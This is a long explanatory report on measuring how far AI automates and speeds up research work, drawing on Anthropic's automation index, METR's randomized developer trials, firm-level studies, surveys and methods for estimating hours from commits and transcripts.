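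The proposed categories could misclassify some of the work of managing AI. Directing, reviewing and debugging AI each have a heading, but a researcher who builds a dashboard to watch thirty agents might well end up under infrastructure and tools, which counts as ordinary research. The tracker would then understate the shift to managing AI where it had gone furthest. A twelfth category would fix this, but a company that adds categories every few months will have trouble comparing one year with the next.

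Chan and colleagues point out that the software would miss mental effort and offline thinking, and that hours can shift for reasons unrelated to AI. They add that hours are hard to combine across researchers who differ in skill or work on different problems.

Privacy is another problem. Employees may not want software to watch their screens all day, and those who know it is watching may behave differently. A company also has reason to be cautious, since competitors could learn from a detailed breakdown what it is working on and what it has automated. Publishing only broad averages would be safer, but these would hide many of the differences that sorting the work is meant to show.

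### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

In September 2026 Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research and called the result its R&D Automation Index. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the index alongside measures of how well people oversee Anthropic's agents and how the company divides its computing power. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development.

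IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes how the index works. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from a sample of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It organised these into a tree of 542 headings, of which 378 are the most detailed. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

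A model can read 15,000 tasks in time for next month's report, which removes one of the main practical arguments for using task length.

Claude is rating Claude, so the ratings may be biased in its favour, but the evidence the judge sees may be a bigger problem. An agent usually leaves a full log of its commands and edits, while Mara's contribution may have been an idea she had on the way home, which left no trace. Even a fair judge who reads only the documents could therefore give the agent too much credit.

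The sample has a similar weakness. Slack messages capture some of the discussion that tickets leave out, but the task list still misses ideas that someone considers and drops without mentioning them. If people do more of this work than AI does, the list underrepresents human work.

"Leads" here means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Anthropic's judge put none of the work at level 5, where AI needs little or no human involvement. It put more than 90% at level 3 or above, so between 64% and 74% was at level 3, where AI does large chunks under close direction.

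This also explains how Claude could write more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May yet lead only 26% of the research in August. If an engineer specifies every function and assembles the pieces, the work counts as collaboration even if Claude wrote all the merged code. The 26% also measures what Claude did, not what it could have done, so it isn't an automatable share in the usual sense. Some researchers may have kept tasks that Claude could already lead, out of habit or because they enjoyed them.

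The share of work that Claude leads has risen very quickly to 26%. IT之家 puts it at under 1% in February, whereas Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026) puts it at 1% in March. Part of the speed may come from counting only work that crosses a threshold. If 90% of the work was already at level 3 or above in February, then a quarter of the work has since moved up one level, from "collaborates" to "leads". That would be a large change in how people work, but "from 1% to 26%" makes it sound as if AI did almost nothing before.

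It is also unclear how to extend the trend, though Epoch AI hopes such lists will eventually make that possible. Adding 25 percentage points every six months would bring the share to 100% in early 2028. If the share had instead kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would have reached 100% by the middle of November 2026. With only a starting figure and an August figure, a forecaster has no good way to choose between these projections or any in between. Even at 100%, people might still be supervising and approving everything.

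The size of the increase from February to July would also depend on whether February's share is calculated from July's tasks or from its own. A list based on July's work leaves out anything staff had stopped doing since February, and includes tasks that may hardly have existed then, such as managing large groups of agents. Economists have the same difficulty when they choose a basket of goods to measure inflation.

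### A share of what?

To turn 378 ratings into one percentage, Anthropic has to decide how much each kind of task counts. In general the index has the form

share led by AI = Σ wᵢ × Lᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Lᵢ is 1 if AI leads task category i (level 4 or 5) and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the category's weight. Neither IT之家 nor Reuters reports the weights. They could be staff hours, numbers of tasks, some judgment of importance, or simply 1 for every category, so readers shouldn't take the 26% as a share of researchers' time.

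If the 26% figure weights each category by its number of tasks, Claude would lead about 3,900 of the 15,000 sampled tasks. Its share of the work measured in hours would be about 10% if its tasks would take a person one hour on average and the others three, or 51% if those averages were reversed. If every category instead has equal weight, 26% would mean that Claude leads about 98 of the 378 categories, and a rare task such as planning the next big training run would count as much as daily debugging.

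If kinds of task are weighted by hours, the index could depend on whose hours they are and when they were measured. Suppose a kind of task took staff 100 hours a month before AI, and now Claude leads it while people supervise for 10 hours. Weighting by current staff time cuts the category's weight by 90% just as Claude takes the lead, which pulls the index down. Weighting by the agents' hours pushes the index up, because they outnumber employees' hours six to one. The pre-AI time of 100 hours is better for estimating how much human work AI has replaced, but somebody must estimate it once the tasks no longer take anyone that long.

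People who prefer to sort by kind of task could take the hours from records made before staff used AI heavily, and the categories from a list like Epoch AI's. Mara's laboratory might find that it used to spend 30% of its time on data cleaning and 5% on choosing experiments, and weight the two accordingly. It would also need to check that the old hours were accurate and find other weights for tasks that didn't exist then.

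Outsiders will also want to check the ratings. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, Park (2026) says this would require a method shared across companies and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations to monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

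An assessment that METR carried out in October gives some idea of how much the public might learn from such arrangements. METR had extensive access to study how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Even people who had seen the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about what it meant.

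## The case for relying on experiments instead of records

People who favour experiments doubt that more records, or better-sorted ones, would settle such disagreements, because no record shows how the same work would have gone otherwise. They would rather randomly assign some of each person's tasks to be done with AI and the rest without it, then compare the results.

### Comparing before with after

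Suppose tickets at Mara's laboratory averaged eight hours in the spring, before it bought coding agents, and five hours in the autumn, a drop of 38%. Over the summer, the laboratory also hired two experienced engineers and finished a difficult project, and these changes alone would have reduced the average to six hours. AI therefore cut the time by only 17%, from six hours to five. The records show the spring and autumn averages, but not what the autumn average would have been without AI.

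If the laboratory instead flips a coin for each autumn ticket and allows AI only on heads, it gets both numbers it needs, an average of five hours with AI and six without. The new engineers work on both groups of tickets, and both come after the difficult project. On average, the coin flips also balance changes that nobody noticed and that an analyst therefore couldn't have corrected for.

A comparison group can help even without random assignment. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after AI agents arrived. Code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed in the same way among 228 developers whose repositories had no agent activity, so the change can't simply be attributed to the agents. Pull request descriptions also got 77% longer, and that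 change was associated with the agents.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), the largest study of this sort, covers 718 firms and about 300 million recorded events, including commits, tickets and calendar entries. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all, and assumes that all these firms would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks and legal approval delay some firms more than others, for reasons unrelated to how fast the firms are growing. That is plausible, but a firm that rushes a tool through legal approval may be rushing other things too, and the records can't rule that out.

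Even if the assumption holds, the answer depends on which records are counted. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but the number of Jira tickets resolved did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. A good experiment therefore needs both random assignment and an outcome measure that AI can't inflate without anyone getting more done.

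### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to meet both requirements, a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

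Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether AI would be allowed for each issue. Because the issues were already listed, a developer couldn't make AI look productive by splitting a job into three smaller ones after learning that AI was allowed. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked on each issue, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

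METR measured the effect as

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time without AI) − 1

so a positive S means that AI made the work slower. The developers finished 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. As an uplift, 19% longer is 1/1.19, or about 0.84.

Issues in the AI group took 34% longer on average, but they were also slightly harder, judging by the forecasts developers made beforehand. The 19% figure comes from a regression that adjusts for those forecasts. Random assignment makes groups alike only on average, and with 246 issues it can still leave a noticeable difference by chance.

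The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were no more accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%. Yet the developers were reasonably good at predicting which issues would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. An engineer's estimate of how long a task will take may therefore deserve more trust than the same engineer's estimate of how much time AI saved.

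Counting lines of code would also have been misleading, because it would have shown a productivity gain during a slowdown. Issues where AI was allowed had 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. Since they also took 19% longer, that comes to roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked.

Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code, the size of the projects and the AI's unreliability. It was larger on issues the developers knew well. These explanations are tentative, since 246 issues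 are too few to divide into many subgroups.

Some objections are weaker. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others. METR found only three cases of cheating in the 54 recordings it checked for it. Developers didn't use AI in about one in six recorded issues where it was allowed, so the 19% slowdown is strictly the effect of having AI available.

This is strong evidence about a narrow setting. Becker and colleagues say that people starting small new projects or working in unfamiliar code might have gained a lot. The result also describes the AI of early 2025, when developers mostly worked alongside a model in an editor instead of handing whole jobs to agents, so it shouldn't serve as an estimate of uplift in late 2026. The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed is the part most likely to have lasted, although nobody has shown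 that it is still as wide.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. It published the findings the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many of them from smaller and newer projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks.

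| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

A plus sign means that tasks took longer with AI, and a minus sign means they took less time. METR's later results, which it writes as speedups of "−18%" and "−4%", therefore both suggest that AI helped. But both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference or slowed people down slightly.

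METR (2026) says developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster. The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to do half the experiment without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

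A few missing tasks of that sort can hide most of the effect. For example, a developer might have ten tasks, nine of which take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the nine, the trial will show a 5% saving. Over all ten, AI reduces the total from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of 50%. A regression on the logarithm of time, which averages the proportional savings across tasks, gives about 24%.

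METR points out that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. That is reassuring only if the missing tasks resemble the others. In the example, the estimate is far too low even though nine-tenths of the tasks are present.

Other problems biased the results in the same direction. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those. If developers abandon the longer tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is.

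Developers' time also became harder to measure. In the first trial, they had spent only about 4% of their time waiting for AI. By late 2025, some would start an agent, work on something unrelated and come back. If a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, 40 minutes on another task and ten minutes checking the result, they have worked on the agent's task for 15 minutes, but will report 55 if they note only the start and finish. Developers running several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Random assignment can't correct this error, because it mostly affects the tasks done with AI.

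*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses the published data to examine how much the missing tasks might matter. AI reduced task time by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developer who seemed to gain the most saved about 25%.

TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the sample, which raised the estimate to about 20%. This figure could be too high, because TFD deliberately favoured large savings. It chose the one-hour cut-off after finding that it produced a bigger difference, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. The figure could also be too low, because the submitted tasks can't show how much time developers would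 have saved on tasks they refused to do by hand. The reanalysis makes METR's explanation more believable, since developers had some idea of where AI would help, but it doesn't give a dependable figure for the true speedup.

### Experiments in companies and universities

METR's trials are small, but companies have run much larger ones by giving an AI tool to some employees, chosen at random, and comparing their output with that of colleagues who didn't have it. These experiments still use records, because the company's own systems count what each person produces.

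The main experiments are now out of date because they tested GitHub Copilot when it mostly suggested the next few lines of code. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes the largest, a trial by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American firm. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. Most of the gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing, so the result conflicts less with METR's finding of a slowdown than it appears to from the averages. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests rose by 13% to 22% at Microsoft and by 8% to 9% at Accenture.

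With thousands of participants randomly assigned to get Copilot or not, a difference between the groups is unlikely to be luck, but it may not be a difference in productivity. Nobody defined beforehand what counted as one unit of work. Becker and colleagues object that Copilot could lead people to divide the same work into more pull requests, or to write longer code that does nothing extra.

Some evidence suggests that work did come in smaller pieces. *Impact of AI-tooling on the Engineering Workspace* compared four companies and found that the effort recorded per ticket fell by 16% after engineers started using Copilot, but didn't change among 750 colleagues without it. If the whole fall came from cutting work into smaller tickets, the same amount of work would produce 19% more tickets (1/0.84 ≈ 1.19) with nobody working faster. Some of the fall may be a real saving in effort, and the companies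 didn't choose the Copilot users at random. But the possible distortion is nearly as large as the gains reported in the field experiments.

Laboratory-style experiments avoid the problem by giving everyone the same task. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, people with Copilot built a simple web server in 56% less time than people without it. A later trial by Paradis and colleagues found a 21% time saving on a more realistic company task. However, the web server task probably made the AI look more useful than it usually is, because similar servers are common in the text that AI models learn from. The task also had automatic tests that showed people when they had finished.

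Trials of coding agents are only beginning to appear. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) recruited social scientists who didn't yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two free months of Claude Code. Six months later, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted more papers to journals or posted more online.

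The extra projects may become papers later, since papers take longer than six months, or AI may have made it easier to start projects that were never worth finishing. The trial can't yet distinguish between these explanations. A laboratory would report an acceleration now if it counted new projects, but not if it counted papers.

The 14% also measures the effect of offering people the tool rather than the effect of using it. In the group with free access, 34% used AI for cleaning data and 42% for statistical analysis, compared with 25% and 35% of the control group. If the extra projects came mostly from the small additional share who used AI because of the offer, the effect on those people was considerably larger than 14%.

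Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. They produced more research than people who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. This doesn't show that the agents caused the difference, because researchers who try new tools early may have been more productive already. The randomized comparison, which rules out that explanation, showed no increase in the number of papers.

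### What people say about their own speed

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to give up AI. Researchers can also use them to ask directly how work would go without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

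A threefold speedup means that tasks take 67% less time, but even the most favourable end of the interval for METR's returning developers was 38% less. Some of this gap may be real, because the survey came a few months later, covered different people and included the kinds of tasks that developers had withheld from the trial. Still, the respondents estimated their own uplift in March 2025 at about 1.3, when METR's first trial was recording an uplift below 1 for experienced developers.

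Anthropic's research staff reported an even higher gain in a March poll, a fourfold increase in output. METR suspects that people answering such polls imagine doing by hand every task they did with AI, including some they would otherwise have skipped. It recommends asking about value, and prioritizing answers from managers or productivity researchers over those from the workers themselves.

The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of the possible error. Developers in the trial believed their uplift was 1.25 (a 20% saving in time) when it was 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated theirs by the same factor, their estimate of 4 would become 2.7, close to the 2.5 that Kwa reached from code output. The agreement may be a coincidence, and nobody knows whether the factor has stayed the same. But correcting for an error of that size would still leave a large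 uplift.

When METR checked its own survey, it found that answers to different questions about value were moderately correlated, although two questions that should have been almost equivalent gave noticeably different results. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

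Surveys can also err in the other direction. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. It used their answers as its main evidence that the model was not close to automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. A respondent who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

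Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a risk threshold. Five of the 16 gave answers that implied a higher chance that it had, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify. Anthropic reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question but was counted in the original report among those who thought the model fell short. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, but relied largely on other evidence, including its own tests.

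A different poll produced the fourfold figure, and this one's faults don't necessarily apply to it. But they make it hard to treat self-reports as overestimates that can all be scaled down by the same factor. The 2025 developers exaggerated with no obvious reason to, whereas Anthropic's 16 employees knew which answer would let their company proceed as planned.

### Work that trials can't reach

METR's trials randomize tasks that developers had already decided to do. They can show whether AI makes those tasks faster, but they leave out tasks that people would never have attempted without it. Some developers in the second trial said they now chose different kinds of tasks to suit their agents. A researcher who uses AI to test ten ideas instead of two may gain far more, or far less, than the time saved on the original two.

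Long projects are also hard to randomize. METR asked the developers in its first trial to keep issues under two hours or break them up. The 246 issues took about two hours each, so the roughly 490 hours of work cost about $74,000 at $150 an hour. The same number of 40-hour tickets would take 9,840 hours and cost almost $1.5 million, if AI made no difference to the time. Such a trial would also last long enough for new models to replace the ones being tested. Yet the 40-hour tickets accounted for 69% of the hours in the invented laboratory's records.

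A whole research programme is even harder to test by experiment, since nobody can assign half of Anthropic to work without AI for a year. In its autumn assessment, METR therefore looked at how fast the company's models were improving. Lorica (2026) reports METR's main result in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

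Measured progress is much closer to research acceleration than task times are. But it still compares before with after, so METR had to estimate how much of the change was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The evidence included staff surveys and about 15 interviews, so the estimate may share some of the uncertainty of self-reports.

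The hardest gap to fill in these experiments is the absence of people who refuse to work without AI, because they probably gain the most from it. METR has considered paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments, and assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. The second design would prevent people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. As a substitute for trials, METR has looked at transcripts of people's sessions with coding agents, including 5,305 from its own staff, according to METR's *Notes*. These transcripts have their own timing problems.

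Another option is to let every participant use AI and compare models. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each spent eight hours of active time speeding up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

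The design fixes the task, measures the result objectively and gives everyone an AI model, so it shows only the difference between two models. People were 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast at this job as they would be by hand, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast, and if Opus 4.6 doubled their speed, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. Both estimates assume that the ratio of 1.8 would be the same at a lower level of performance, such as the one people could reach by hand. To find the total uplift, somebody would still have to do the job without AI.

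## Whether the records show how long work took

The 100-ticket calculation assumed that the laboratory's recorded durations were correct and already on METR's scale. Mara's records were badly wrong, but one ticket is weak evidence, and the errors might cancel out over thousands of tickets. That depends on the kind of record and whose time it covers.

### Logged hours

Logged hours come closest to active time. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used 1,000 Jira tickets from open-source projects. Each ticket had a developer's advance estimate and the time developers logged for the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also estimated the time, using only the ticket's title and description.

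They compared the estimates with the tracked times using the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings of the same tickets agree. It is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if one ranking doesn't help predict the other. The developers scored 0.50 and Claude scored 0.44, which is surprisingly good for a model that had never seen the code. Giving Claude ten solved examples lowered its score to 0.39. Claude was further behind the developers on the correlation between the logarithms of estimated and tracked time, which takes account of how far apart the times are. On that measure, the developers scored 0.67 and Claude scored 0.46.

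None of these figures is high enough to estimate precisely how long a single ticket took. Suppose a team's typical ticket takes four hours, and about two thirds of its tickets take between 1 and 16 hours. Someone who knows nothing else about a ticket can already give that range. If Claude estimates four hours, and the analyst has corrected for any consistent bias, the range narrows only to about 1.2 to 14 hours. A developer's estimate of four hours would narrow it to about 1.4 to 11 hours.

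In a group of 100 tickets, independent errors mostly cancel, and the typical error in the group's average (on a logarithmic scale) is a factor of about 1.13, compared with 3.4 for a single ticket. An analyst could then say with some confidence that data-cleaning tickets take longer than documentation tickets. But if the titles of debugging tickets regularly make the work sound easier than it is, as Mara's might, averaging even a thousand of them won't remove that error.

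Claude also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, which can greatly distort a count of hours. Suppose a model's estimates shrink the invented laboratory's tickets towards four hours, so that one-hour tickets appear to take two hours and 40-hour tickets about 12.6. The tickets would still be in the right order, but the long ones would seem to account for 35% of the hours instead of 69%, and the automatable share of hours would seem to be 60% instead of 36%.

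The tracked times may also be wrong. Mara logged exactly the four hours she had estimated, not the six and a half she had worked. In a test like Anthropic's, her estimate would count as perfect. If many developers fill in their hours from memory with the estimate in front of them, the correlation of 0.50 overstates how accurate their estimates were.

### An 80% saving, before checking

The Jira test was a check on a method that Anthropic wanted to use more widely. Its researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai and make two estimates for each: how long a professional would have needed without AI, and how long the person took with it. The saving is

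time saved = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and the estimated time saving was about 80%. In the most extreme cases, people developed a curriculum in 11 minutes, work that Claude estimated would normally take 4.5 hours.

Claude's estimates barely changed when the researchers reworded the question, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. The wording therefore adds little noise, but a model that always guessed twice the true time would be just as consistent.

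A bigger problem is that the conversations don't show what people did afterwards. An 80% saving reduces a 90-minute task to 18 minutes. If the person then spends half an hour checking and correcting the answer, the task takes 48 minutes, so the saving drops to 47% and the uplift falls from 5 to about 1.9. With an hour of checking, the saving is 13% and the uplift is about 1.15. Anthropic acknowledges leaving this time out and notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings.

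### From commits to hours

Many teams never log their hours, but their commits have time stamps, which an analyst can use to estimate working time. A short gap between commits suggests that the person kept working, and a long gap suggests that they stopped. The analyst chooses a cutoff, starts a new session after every longer gap, and adds up the time from the first to the last commit of each session.

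*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) used this method to time a project that twice rebuilt the Atari 2600 games console in software. With a three-hour cutoff, the project's 373 commits over 29 days formed 52 sessions totalling 137 hours. The total was 106 hours with a two-hour cutoff and 162 hours with a four-hour cutoff.

The paper calls the result "insensitive" to the cutoff, although the highest total is 53% above the lowest. Either total is good enough for the paper's purpose of showing that a job comparable to many person-years of earlier work took only days. A laboratory trying to detect an uplift of 1.2 or 1.5 would need much better data.

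About 20 of the 372 gaps account for the difference between the 106-hour and 162-hour estimates. Raising the cutoff from two hours to three adds 31 hours, all from gaps between two and three hours long, so there must be 11 to 15 of them. By the same reasoning, there are seven or eight gaps of three to four hours. The time stamps can't show whether somebody spent these gaps debugging or taking a break.

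The method also misses any work done before the first commit of each session. Half an hour of such work per session would add 26 hours to the Atari project. The error is worse for Mara's ticket, because she made two commits 94 hours apart. Each counts as a separate session of zero length, so her total is zero hours.

The 137 hours also don't measure anyone's working time. Coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, wrote large parts of the code on their own, and Maier and colleagues point out that agents don't work in eight-hour shifts. A series of commits at three in the morning may come from an agent whose user is asleep. The people involved may have worked far fewer than 137 hours, or they may have planned the next step during time the method counts as idle.

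A single cutoff treats every gap as either all work or all rest. Stenzel (2026), in *Estimating Software Contribution Time from Git and GitHub Metadata*, starts from a method by Buchner and Riehle with finer rules:

- A gap of less than six hours between one person's commits counts entirely as work.
- For a gap of 6 to 12 hours, the method makes an allowance for the night.
- A gap of 12 to 36 hours counts in part, depending on how many commits others made in the meantime.
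- After a longer gap, the method ignores the time stamps and estimates the time from the number of lines changed.

The last rule leaves the most room for error. Buchner and Riehle's formula allows 258.6 minutes for any such commit, plus 0.043 minutes per line. Stenzel recalculates the formula for each code base, and for a large one belonging to Porsche it becomes 33.6 minutes plus 0.0068 minutes per line. The estimate for a 100-line change after a long weekend is therefore 4.4 hours with the first formula and 34 minutes with the second. If both of Mara's commits fall under this rule and change few lines, the first formula gives at least 8.6 hours and the second just over one, compared with the 6.5 hours she worked.

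Some teams squash all of a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can leave a single time stamp for weeks of work. Stenzel's program restores the original commits from GitHub. It also removes commits that changed nothing, and it excludes extremely large changes, such as automatically generated code, when calculating the time per line.

These corrections, along with some smaller changes, cut the total for one of GitHub's own projects from about 1,549 hours to about 1,050. The longest time for a single commit fell from 142 hours to 7.5. In the Porsche code base, however, Stenzel couldn't restore the original commits because somebody had deleted the branches that held them.

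The corrected figures are more believable, since nobody spends 142 hours on one commit without a break. But neither project had tracked its hours, so Stenzel couldn't test whether 1,050 hours was more accurate than 1,549. The program also doesn't filter out bots, so it would count hours for an agent's commits as if a person had written them.

### Having a model estimate human time

Once agents write much of the code, even perfect time stamps don't show how long a person would have needed. Several groups now try to fill this gap by having a model read the finished work and estimate that time.

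METR estimated how much Claude Code sped up the work of seven of its technical staff, using 5,305 transcripts they produced in January 2026. It used GPT-5 to estimate, from condensed transcripts, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR measured the time people actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time by the time spent gave speedups of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

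Counting ten-minute periods avoids counting someone's time twice when they run two agents at once. But a person who types a request, reads the result and then types another is credited with 20 minutes of work, whether the reading took 15 minutes or an hour. Careful reviewers would therefore seem to save more time than they do.

METR checked the model against 34 human estimates. The two usually agreed within a factor of two or three, and the model's estimate was higher in most cases. One likely reason is that the model tended to count work as successful when a user left a session without complaining. Another is that people specialise in certain tasks and do them faster than the general "experienced engineer" whose time the model was estimating. METR treats its speedups as a soft upper bound because of these high estimates and because staff used AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done.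 For one employee whose pull requests METR examined, such work made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

The model in Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) had the opposite bias. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, collected 258 sessions from 126 users and asked the users how long the work would have taken without Devin. The model's first estimates were about half as high as the users', so Cognition scaled them up. About half of the corrected estimates were then within a factor of two of the users' figures.

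Cognition has an interest in the result, since customers can multiply the hours by an engineer's pay to see what Devin is worth to them. Scaling the estimates to match users' answers also builds in any exaggeration by those users. Some knew they were talking to Cognition, and keen customers may have been more willing to answer. But Cognition also lowers the estimates by counting only code that somebody merged and by assuming that the imaginary engineer already has the right expertise.

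Even after the correction, the users' total was 1.4 times the model's. Cognition explains this with an example. If the model estimates two hours and the true time is equally likely to be one hour or four, the estimate is off by a factor of two either way, but the average true time is 2.5 hours. Adding up many such estimates gives a total that is too low, even though the errors can cancel when an analyst compares groups on a logarithmic scale.

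The correlations from the three checks look easy to compare, but they measure agreement with different things.

| Study | What the model read | What its estimates were compared with | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ticket titles and descriptions | Tracked times for 1,000 tickets | 0.46 |
| Cognition | Full records of agent sessions | Users' estimates for 233 sessions | 0.74 |
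| METR | Condensed transcripts | Staff estimates for 34 transcripts | 0.83 |

Some of the improvement down the table is probably real, because a transcript contains much more than a title. Cognition's model did worse when it was given only the edits to the code. But the two higher figures measure agreement with people who were also guessing. A model and an engineer may both estimate that a bug would take a day to fix by hand when it would take three.

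Epoch AI had three models estimate how long each pull request merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken without AI. It had no human estimates to compare these with. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these contributor-days contained work that would have taken an engineer at least 24 hours without AI, compared with 2% a year earlier.

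The earlier figure is unreliable because 2% of the 101 days in that quarter is only two days. In the last quarter of 2025 the share was 1% of 578 days, so the recent rise is clear enough. The amount of work behind it is less clear. The three models ranked the pull requests almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but the highest estimate for a typical pull request was 2.5 times the lowest, so a day that one model estimated at 24 hours of work could be ten hours by another's estimate.

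The days worked are also uncertain, because Epoch AI divides the hours for a pull request evenly among the days with commits. If a person works for three days and commits once, all the work appears to have been done in one day. Longer gaps between commits could therefore produce more "24-hour days" without any speedup. Epoch AI treats the estimates only as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

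### Whose time the records contain

Even if a laboratory's time records are perfectly accurate, it has to adjust the hours before comparing them with a METR time horizon, because its staff know their own code and most of the people METR timed were new to the task.

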